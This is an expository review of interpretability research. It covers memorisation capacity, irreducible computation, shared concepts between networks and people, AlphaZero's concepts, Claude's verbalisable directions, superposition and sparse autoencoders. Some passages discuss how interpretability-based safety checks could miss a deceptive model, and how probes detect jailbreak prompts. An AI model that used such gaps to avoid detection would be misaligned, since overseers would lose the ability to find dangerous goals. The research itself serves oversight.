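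Some of the 2 terabytes is redundant. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found that storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce the amount of knowledge its models could hold, though 4 bits reduced it a lot. But halving the file would still leave about 1,270 years of reading, so this kind of compression is far from enough to produce something a person could read.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a kilobyte which reproduced everything a model does would make the model unnecessary. An explanation can be shorter than a full reproduction for two reasons. It can use what its reader already knows. "This part detects French" is four words long because the reader knows what French is, and nobody could build a French detector from those words alone. It can also leave things out, though Hendrycks and Hiscott object that much of a model's complexity deals with unusual cases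 that no simple rule covers, and that these are often where the risks arise. This is a serious objection to using a summary as a safety guarantee, but a weaker one to the existence of useful summaries, since a description could cover both the general procedure and where it stops applying.

An explanation can be much longer than a paragraph and still meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criterion, which is that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. If the length grew with the square root of that number, explaining a network with a trillion parameters might take a million words, or about 67 hours of reading. If it grew with the three-quarters power, the explanation might take a billion words, or 7.6 years of continuous reading. Both would meet the criterion, which excludes explanations that grow as fast as the network but does not ensure that the explanation of any particular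 network is short enough to use.

### Stored facts

Even this permissive criterion may be too strict for a network's factual knowledge. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information small language models can hold. They trained the models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence 704. Random sequences contain nothing to generalise from, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. Morris and colleagues measured how many bits each model saved in encoding its training data, and kept enlarging the data until the total number of bits saved stopped rising.

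The amount the models stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 35,700 sequences. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to models with hundreds of billions is an extrapolation. But other methods give similar results. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter in models that saw each of a set of invented facts 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews this work and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also reports a separate finding that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size.

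A trillion-parameter model that stored 2 bits of unrelated facts per parameter would hold 250 gigabytes of facts. No complete description of the model could be much shorter than that, and a description of a model twice as large would have to be about twice as long. A complete description would therefore fail the criterion, because its length would not grow more slowly than the number of parameters.

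These figures are for how much models can hold, and real models may hold less. There seem to be enough facts to fill even very large models, if obscure facts are included. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. A trillion-parameter model could hold far more than that, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, if it saw the data 100 times.

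On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more data, memorisation fell and the models began to learn general patterns. This does not show that large training sets force models to find short descriptions, because Morris and colleagues count something as memorised only if a reference model, trained on far more text, does not predict it equally well. A fact that appears in thousands of documents, such as the name of a film star's mother, can therefore count as general knowledge, even though it is arbitrary and a full description of the model would still have to include it.

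Bushnaq expects models to contain such facts and does not think they make a model hard to understand. He compares them to data on a hard disk. Researchers could set the stored data aside and explain the rest of the algorithm, including how it selects what to look up and when, just as someone can understand how a telephone directory works without learning any of the numbers. If this is right, a network's algorithms may have a short description even though its full content does not.

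This requires the network to keep its facts separate from its procedures. Segerie suggested that a chess program's apparent skill might partly consist of memorised endgames. A table of endgames would be easy to set aside, but thousands of small exceptions might instead change how the program evaluates every position, and removing them would then leave no tidy algorithm. Capacity measurements cannot distinguish these cases because they measure how many bits a network stores, not how it uses them.

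### Irreducible and fractured computations

A short description of a system may also not help anyone predict what it does. Stephen Wolfram's standard example is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells that update in steps. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. Yet the resulting pattern looks random, and nobody knows a general way to predict a distant step that is much quicker than running all the steps before it. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

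In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argued that the computation in trained networks often has no short description. To make training easier to watch, he replaced neural networks with grids of cells in which different cells could follow different simple rules. He changed the rules at random, one at a time, and kept any change that did not make the result worse. This was enough to produce systems that did what he wanted, such as growing a pattern that died out after a set number of steps. He usually found that they did it through complicated behaviour with no recognisable plan. He compared the process to building a wall from irregular stones that happen to fit, and he doubts that such systems generally have an explanation that people could follow.

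Wolfram showed that selecting systems by their results can produce ones that work for no visible reason. He did not show that these systems have no explanation, and they were tiny. Many of them also only had to hit a fixed target, not handle unseen cases, so selection did not favour general rules. Wolfram holds that irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist. Interpretability researchers need the behaviour they care about to be in one of these pockets.

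Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a related problem in actual neural networks. They studied small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues then conventionally trained other networks to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced almost identical images.

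The networks were very different internally. In the bred network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye without affecting the rest of the picture. In the conventionally trained one, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of representation fractured, because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another.

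This matters for the argument from generalisation because the bred network used a compact way of drawing the skull, while the trained network produced the same picture by a messier route. A short description of what a network computes may therefore be a poor description of how the network does so. Success on new examples is at most evidence that the input-output behaviour has a short description, whereas mechanistic interpretability studies the steps in between. However, each of these networks learned a single picture and never had to generalise to another. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models are fractured in the same way, but they did not demonstrate it.

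Vaintrob's response to Segerie is a general reply to arguments that interpretability cannot work, so it also applies to Wolfram and to Kumar and colleagues. He concedes that some networks' workings could in principle be impossible to recover, and that a complete explanation of a network, down to the neuron, is neither likely nor desirable. But he argues that training produces only learnable networks, which may be much easier to interpret than the worst possible ones. Similarly, no method can analyse every possible program, yet engineers can often prove that a particular program written by people behaves as intended.

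Vaintrob thinks real systems tend to be modular and to have separate scales. For example, an engineer can check whether a bridge is stable by treating it as balls and rods, because the arrangement of crystals in the steel affects its stability only through a few large-scale quantities, such as heat and strain. A language model might similarly have small circuits that copy names, larger structures that parse grammar or keep track of a chess position, and perhaps basic elements of reasoning above those. If only a handful of high-level behaviours were active for each word, researchers could check every word for deception without understanding all the lower-level structure.

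Such a model could be fractured at the small scale and still have a short description at a larger one. Vaintrob calls this account of language models a "plausible myth" and says he would not give any of his stories a probability above 50%. A plausible account is enough to answer the claim that interpretability is bound to fail, but answering the weaker claim that it will probably fail requires evidence that the scales are separate, which Vaintrob says may be hard to prove.

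### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, starts from a different presumption. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman of ARC turned this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits made of simple logical operations on bits.

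In a reversible circuit, every output comes from exactly one input. If such a circuit maps 30 bits to 30 bits, about a million of its inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, about one in 1,024 of these inputs, or about 1,024 in total, should produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that a random circuit has no such inputs is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so if a particular circuit has none, something about how it is built presumably explains this.

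Neyman conjectures that for every circuit with this property, a short piece of advice lets a fast checking program recognise the property. The checker may wrongly accept at most 1% of random circuits, so the advice need not be a proof. "Short" means at most polynomial in the size of the circuit, which rules out checking every input, since the number of inputs doubles with each extra bit.

The conjecture is unproven, and even if it is true, it is too weak to support the comprehensibility assumption. A polynomial length could be the square of the circuit's size, so the explanation could be far longer than the circuit and fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criterion. The conjecture also covers only striking regularities, so it does not imply that an arbitrary fact stored in a network has any explanation beyond its having been in the training data.

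ARC can accept these limits because it does not need people to read the explanations. It hopes algorithms will find and use them, for instance to estimate how often a model would fail in a rare situation, or to notice when the usual explanation of the model's good behaviour no longer applies.

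## Can people grasp the concepts a network uses?

A short description of a network is useless to people who cannot understand the concepts in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts the machine can use, $C_M$, from the concepts people already understand, $C_H$. The overlap, $C_M \cap C_H$, contains concepts such as "spider" or "past tense", which researchers can recognise as soon as they find them. The machine's other concepts, $C_M \setminus C_H$, are new to people, who may be able to learn them with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. Alien concepts are those that people could not understand even with such help.

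Only concepts alien to humans are a problem for the assumption that people can understand a network's internals, because researchers can learn the others through study. How much study they need depends on what they already know. A chess grandmaster, for example, already has concepts that a beginner would need to learn.

Showing that people can grasp a concept is much easier than showing that they can't, because one person learning it is enough, while even a hundred failures may just reflect a bad explanation. The evidence on whether networks use concepts people can't grasp is therefore mostly indirect. It consists of general reasons to expect networks and people to share concepts, and a few attempts to read or teach the concepts of particular networks.

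### Why concepts might overlap

Different learners might arrive at the same concepts because some concepts fit the world better than others. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. He argues that for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much shorter than a full description of it. A litre of air contains over 10²² molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on anything outside the container. Wentworth also conjectures that many kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that these are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.

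A bent coin shows how this could happen. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time, and two people each watch a different 500 flips. The two sets have only the coin's bias in common. Each person can estimate that bias to within about two percentage points, so they end up with nearly the same number.

But both people in this example want to predict the coin. A network trained to predict text may need quantities that people have had little use for, such as the exact number of characters in the current line. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, recall the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's view that each organism lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of thermal gradients and a bat's of echoes. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes it plausible that networks share many concepts with people, but how many they share is an empirical question.

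### What image and text networks share

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They suggested that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether the networks were trained on images, text or something else. Researchers have tried to measure this convergence.

Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. An image network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. The two kinds of list are not directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each item $i$, they found the $k$ pictures closest to it according to the image network, $N^{\text{image}}_k(i)$, and the $k$ captions closest to it according to the language model, $N^{\text{text}}_k(i)$. The score is the average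 share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^{\text{image}}_k(i)\cap N^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k}$$

With $k=10$, Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher, though the scores were low. Koepke and colleagues report a score of 0.135 for one typical pair of networks, which means that an average of 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched. Two random lists would share about 0.1 neighbours on average.

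Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once, and similarity on these measures also appeared to rise with scale. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced much of this rise to two artefacts. First, larger networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and when the lists are long relative to the number of items, even unrelated representations score as similar. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600.

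Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures many times and repeating the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They set the new zero point at a score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. If the real score is 0.40 and this threshold is 0.36, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.06.

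After this correction, the measures of the whole arrangement no longer rose systematically with scale. The correlation between the best known of them, centred kernel alignment, and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

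You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison had changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and use them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it links all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. Agreement on this measure also remained after the correction and generally rose with the networks' capacity. When they also required the lengths of the shared links or the distances between shared neighbours to match closely, the scores dropped and the trend flattened.

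Koepke and colleagues questioned how much the neighbour score shows. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some are barely related to the picture because the collection contains nothing closer. They kept the same queries but enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The ten-neighbour score between image and text networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores between two networks of the same kind, such as two image networks, held steady. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the larger collections, agreement between image and text networks also held steady. So the two kinds of network put a picture and its caption in the same broad region but arrange the contents of that region differently. The gain in agreement from better language models levelled off among recent ones, and richer captions did not produce agreement on the details.

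These re-analyses leave the Platonic hypothesis with much less support, but networks can differ a great deal in their details without using concepts alien to people. Koepke and colleagues illustrate such differences with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the image network's nearest neighbours are cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same model of car. People understand both a car's pose and its model.

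Conversely, even a perfect match would not show which properties either network used to arrange the items, because all these scores compare only the arrangements. Still, the coarse agreement suggests that everyday categories such as "car" are a reasonable place to start looking, particularly since people wrote the captions.

### New words for a network's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that existing words are therefore inadequate for explaining AI systems. Suppose a researcher labels a direction "politeness" because it is active on polite sentences. If the network's concept also covers legal disclaimers and leaves out polite jokes, people who read the label will make wrong predictions, and they may not notice because the word is familiar.

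Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words, some for human concepts that people want to teach machines and some for machine concepts that people need to learn. A useful new word must be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. Technical vocabularies usually grow this way. Physicists, for example, coined the word "entropy" instead of reusing a word that already meant something else.

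In one proof of concept, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They left the model's existing weights unchanged and trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word, so that a prompt containing the word would produce the intended kind of answer. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied.

The experiment shows that a single new word can refer to something a model can act on. However, people already understand length and variety, so these two words convey human concepts to the model. The comprehensibility assumption depends on people learning concepts that originate in the model. A new word does not make that easier by itself, since someone still has to explain what it means.

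### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good test of that direction. The program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became far stronger than any person. It did not get any concepts it shares with chess players by imitating them, and its strength suggests that it may also have concepts they lack.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's activations for chess concepts and represented each one as a direction. They kept only concepts that another network could learn from example positions and that seemed new relative to human games. For each concept, they collected positions in which it mattered most. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best move in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's choices. All four did better afterwards on new positions that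 illustrated the same concepts.

This result is striking because the concepts were chosen for being unfamiliar and came from a system that plays better than the people who were taught them. It makes it hard to maintain that any knowledge a superhuman system encodes beyond what people have must be incomprehensible to them. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero "may" encode such knowledge, and that this knowledge is not ultimately beyond human grasp.

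The second of these claims is too broad if it refers to all of AlphaZero's knowledge. The researchers had filtered out concepts that another network could not learn from examples, which probably removed many of the concepts people would find hardest. The study therefore does not estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn. With only four players, it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts rather than from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play.

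The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than definitions. A player may learn to recognize positions where a quiet move is right without being able to say what those positions have in common. That is enough to play better chess, but an explanation of a network has to let people predict when the concept will be active and what the network will do with it. Grandmasters are also among the best possible students of chess concepts, and many tasks that networks perform have no human experts of comparable skill.

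### Concepts that a language model can put into words

Language models might seem an easier case, since they learn from text that people wrote. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model could express, even if it never does. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to output that token, either immediately or later.

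The effect of changing an activation depends on the text, so they averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The table $J_\ell$ records how much, on average, a small change in each number of the first list changes each number of the second. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ translates them into the last layer's format, and the model's usual output step then converts them into a ranking of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

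Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction without changing the rest of the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

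The model can also use the same direction to answer different kinds of question. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model gave the correct capital, language and continent for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. At least some of the model's internal steps therefore involve concepts that people already have, and the model uses them much as a person would expect.

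These concepts make up only a small part of the activations. About 25 of the word directions are active at a time, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance, but their influence on multi-step reasoning is far larger. Gurnee and colleagues identified the hidden concept in 90 questions without using the lens. They then split its representation into a part that the word directions could express, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant word directions at their original values, the answer changed as expected in only 6% of trials.

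However, much of the model's behavior does not depend on these directions. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across many layers. The model could then hardly answer any questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

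Gurnee and colleagues found that many of the features in the other 90%, outside the word directions, deal with syntax and low-level bookkeeping, so it would be a mistake to call that portion alien. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, so it must have kept track of the length somehow, but no number appeared in the lens. The number did appear when the task was to state the length. People understand the concept of line length, even if the model's version of it isn't usually attached to a word.

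The study can't rule out alien concepts either, because the lens translates everything into words from the vocabulary. If the model used a concept that had no word, the lens would show a vague mixture of related words, or nothing recognisable. Gurnee and colleagues met this ambiguity when their exchanges often failed for small numbers. The model may compute with small numbers somewhere outside the word directions, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't line up with words such as "three". In roughly the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise, and it is also unclear whether the lens fails there or has nothing to find.

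Hewitt and colleagues' worry about familiar words also applies to the concepts the lens does find. The model's "spider" behaves like the human concept when the question is about legs, but that is a limited test. When Gurnee and colleagues measured the model's full representations of various concepts, the word directions accounted for a median of only 6–7% of their variance. The rest might be irrelevant to meaning, or it might contain distinctions that the English word leaves out. To find out, researchers would have to start from directions that affect the model's behaviour, whether or not they match a word, and test whether people can learn to predict when each direction is active.

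### Does interpretability rise and then fall with capability?

Olah has conjectured that the share of a network's concepts people can understand depends on how capable the network is. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), after long discussions with him. On this view, very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Concepts become clearer as networks approach roughly human level. Beyond that, they remain clear-cut but become increasingly alien.

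On this view, interpretability would get easier for a while as AI improves, then fail on the systems that are hardest to supervise in other ways. Hubinger thinks the final decline may occur only if people work without AI assistance.

Hubinger's evidence for the rising part is that Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image network. These are only two networks, and they differ in design as well as ability. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later reported evidence against the conjecture in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They showed people images that strongly activated a unit and asked them which of two new images would also activate it. None of the nine image networks they tested was easier to interpret by this measure than InceptionV1, although several were much newer and better at their task. They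 mainly tested individual units, so the newer networks could still have clear concepts along other directions.

Gurnee and colleagues' results on language models fit the conjecture slightly better. Swapping one hidden concept for another worked in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three Claude models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. But they tested only one family of models, and only concepts that have a word. A model could get better at using such concepts while also acquiring more concepts that have no word.

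AlphaZero is relevant to the falling part of the curve because it plays chess well above human level. The grandmasters' progress suggests that concepts do not all become incomprehensible as soon as a system overtakes people. This is compatible with a gradual decline, in which useful concepts take more and more effort to learn. AlphaZero also shows a problem with the curve, which treats capability as a single quantity. It is superhuman at chess but can't read a sentence, while a language model may know more medicine than any doctor and still make mistakes that a child would not. If the conjecture is right, a single system could have muddled concepts in one area, familiar ones in another and alien ones in a third.

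## Is the computation built from linear, sparse features?

Even if people can understand a network's concepts, researchers must first find them in the activations, and most of their tools can detect only concepts represented in one form. The usual assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature is a direction, a layer's activations are a weighted sum of these directions, and only a few features are active on any one input. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides the common version of this hypothesis into two claims: all representations in a large language model lie along one-dimensional lines, and the model's state is a sparse sum of them.

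### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with 4,096 neurons has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs to keep track of many more things than that. Superposition would get around this limit by giving the features overlapping directions. The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\quad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

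To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative readings are interference, since the second and third features are absent. A standard neuron replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU, which corrects the readings to 1, 0 and 0.

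If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU changes the −1 to zero, which leaves the right two features at half their true strength. If all three are active with strength 1, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

So the arrangement works only if the features are sparse, meaning each is inactive on most inputs. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, an active feature coincides with another about 2% of the time. If each is active on half of inputs, this happens 75% of the time.

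Pairs of features interfere less in large layers. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. But the interference adds up as more features become active. With 100 other features active at strength 1, the typical error in a reading is about 0.16. With 4,000, it is almost 1, about as large as the signal.

In the two-feature case, someone who knew that at most two features were active could still work out that (0.5, 0.87) means the first two are at full strength. But this requires comparing possible combinations, which a single weighted sum followed by ReLU can't do in every case. Researchers run into the same limitation when they try to recover features from outside the network.

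### What a sparse autoencoder is designed to find

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It learns a dictionary of directions, the columns of a matrix $D$, and describes each list of activations $x$ with a list of strengths $z$, one per direction. Training looks for the dictionary and strengths that minimise

$$\sum_x \lVert x-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda R(z),\qquad z\ge 0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the actual activations and the rebuilt ones. It reflects the assumption of linearity, because the autoencoder can rebuild activations only by adding up fixed directions. The second term reflects the assumption of sparsity. $R(z)$ is usually the sum of the feature strengths or the number of strengths that aren't zero, and a larger $\lambda$ penalizes each additional active direction more. The dictionary has more directions than the layer has dimensions,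 which allows superposition. The condition $z\ge 0$ means that a feature can be present or absent but never negative.

The formula doesn't specify how to compute $z$. An autoencoder computes it in one step, by applying a simple function to a weighted sum. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that this function restricts which concepts the autoencoder can find. With ReLU, a direction is active only on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else. A variant called JumpReLU has the same restriction. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest directions and sets the rest to zero, which suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of directions.

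Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial data in which clusters of points stood for concepts. They placed some clusters in a plane so that no flat boundary could isolate them. They scored how well the best single direction picked out a cluster, where 1 meant that the direction was active on all of the cluster's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate and at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In another experiment, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, so a value of $k$ that suited one cluster was wrong for the others.

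Hindupur and colleagues also built an autoencoder that activates directions according to how far the activations are from learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and it matched image classes better than the other designs on the activations of DINOv2, an image network. But it works well only if distance separates the concepts, and it can break a concept into overly specific pieces. They conclude that no single design suits every network, and that a researcher who switches designs may find new concepts and lose old ones. The artificial clusters were meant to violate each design's assumptions, so those experiments don't measure how often language models violate them.

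### The weak and the strong hypothesis

In a 2024 personal essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two claims that researchers often conflate. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith thought the evidence for the weak hypothesis was good. But finding many linear features is not strong evidence that networks contain nothing else.

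Smith treated monosemanticity as a separate assumption, under which each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity both hold, a large enough catalogue of directions and their meanings would completely describe the network, and people could check its safety by going through the catalogue. Smith thought some research plans depended on this conclusion, even though many researchers would hesitate to defend it explicitly.

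His doubts about monosemanticity start with how hard it is to say what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" could be one concept or a compound of many breeds. A larger dictionary doesn't resolve this and can make it worse. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A dictionary of those six directions needs two for every input. A dictionary of nine directions can give each combination, such as "red triangle", its own entry, so it needs only one per input. A penalty on the number of active directions therefore favours the larger dictionary, which no longer records that colour and shape vary separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, the larger dictionary would have 100 entries instead of 20.

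Some variables may also have no meaning in terms of the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step five times keeps a counter. Anyone who knows the program can easily understand the counter, but a researcher who looked only at the texts that made it active would probably find no pattern. A direction's role can depend on context too. Smith found directions in small language models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical circuit, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested something more specific.

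Smith's main argument against the strong hypothesis is that a system can act on knowledge without representing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess player may consult a mental picture of the board, but if using the picture required a further explicit representation, and using that one required another, the player would never move. At some point the system must respond correctly without consulting another representation. A network's knowledge of how knights move might therefore consist of many circuits and rules of thumb, with no direction representing the rule itself.

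AlphaZero is a clearer example of tacit knowledge. It may prefer a move because a long search through possible continuations gave that move a better average outcome, and in that case there may be no activation that represents the reason. But the search is ordinary code that runs outside the network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights. The example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible.

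If it is common, researchers could search a model for a direction that represents deception or a harmful goal, find none, and still have a dangerous model. Smith compared this to bacteria, which behave as though they were trying to reproduce but do not represent that goal. His argument matters less to researchers who only want to find some examples of worrying behaviour, because networks do represent many interesting things explicitly.

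A commenter on the essay noted that researchers can't yet use existing techniques to tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or whether it is true but people can't interpret the features. Smith agreed that the hypothesis is hard to test on its own, but he thought stronger versions predict a definite set of features that a large enough, well-tuned autoencoder should converge on. He knew of no evidence for such convergence, even in toy models.

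### Do autoencoders converge on the network's own features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether autoencoders converge on the same features. They trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, dictionaries of 131,000 directions shared only 30% of their features. They found the same pattern at multiple layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several autoencoder designs. TopK autoencoders varied more than ReLU ones, even at the same level of sparsity. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than an exhaustive list of the features the model truly uses.

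A defender of the strong hypothesis could reply that the dictionaries were too small. If the layer had about 437,000 features and each autoencoder found 131,000 of them at random, two dictionaries would share about 30% of their features. Both would be incomplete samples of a real list, and larger dictionaries should agree more. Different runs might also divide the same concepts differently, with one learning a single "dog" feature and the other learning features for individual breeds. Hindupur and colleagues suggest another cause, a mismatch between the autoencoder's design and the geometry of the activations.

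These replies don't help someone who wants to certify a model by reading through a single catalogue of features. Roughly 92,000 of the 131,000 entries would have been different with a different random start, and a dangerous feature is not guaranteed to be among the entries that would have stayed the same.

Readable entries are also weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody can inspect 131,000 directions by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each direction based on texts that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict how strongly other texts will activate the direction, and the score measures how well the predictions match. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared trained language models with ones that had random weights and found that such scores did not distinguish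 between them.

Directions in an untrained network can be easy to label accurately because its activations still depend on the input, and text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences. A direction that is active on one particular word is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. The finding refutes neither the weak nor the strong hypothesis, because an untrained network has no learned features to represent. It does undermine the inference that the network learned a feature because a direction has a good label. Causal tests, such as swapping Claude's directions for France and China, support that inference better, because an untrained network has no correct answers to change.

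Average scores can also mislead when a few dictionary entries matter much more than the rest. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a hypothetical dictionary in which most entries each respond to one pair of adjacent words, but a few unintelligible entries account for nearly all of the reconstructed activations. This dictionary would still have an excellent average score. They recommend giving more weight to directions that are active more often.

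The same team tested whether autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting prompts that ask for something harmful. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, for instance because they asked for the number of words in a dangerous request. The team compared two kinds of classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. A linear probe could use a weighted sum of all the activations, while the other classifier could use only a few dictionary directions. The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks not seen in training. They expected the dictionary to help on this test because a classifier restricted to a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on accidents of the training data.

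Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single dictionary direction could fit even the training prompts. About 20 directions together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt, so it must have discarded some of the relevant information.

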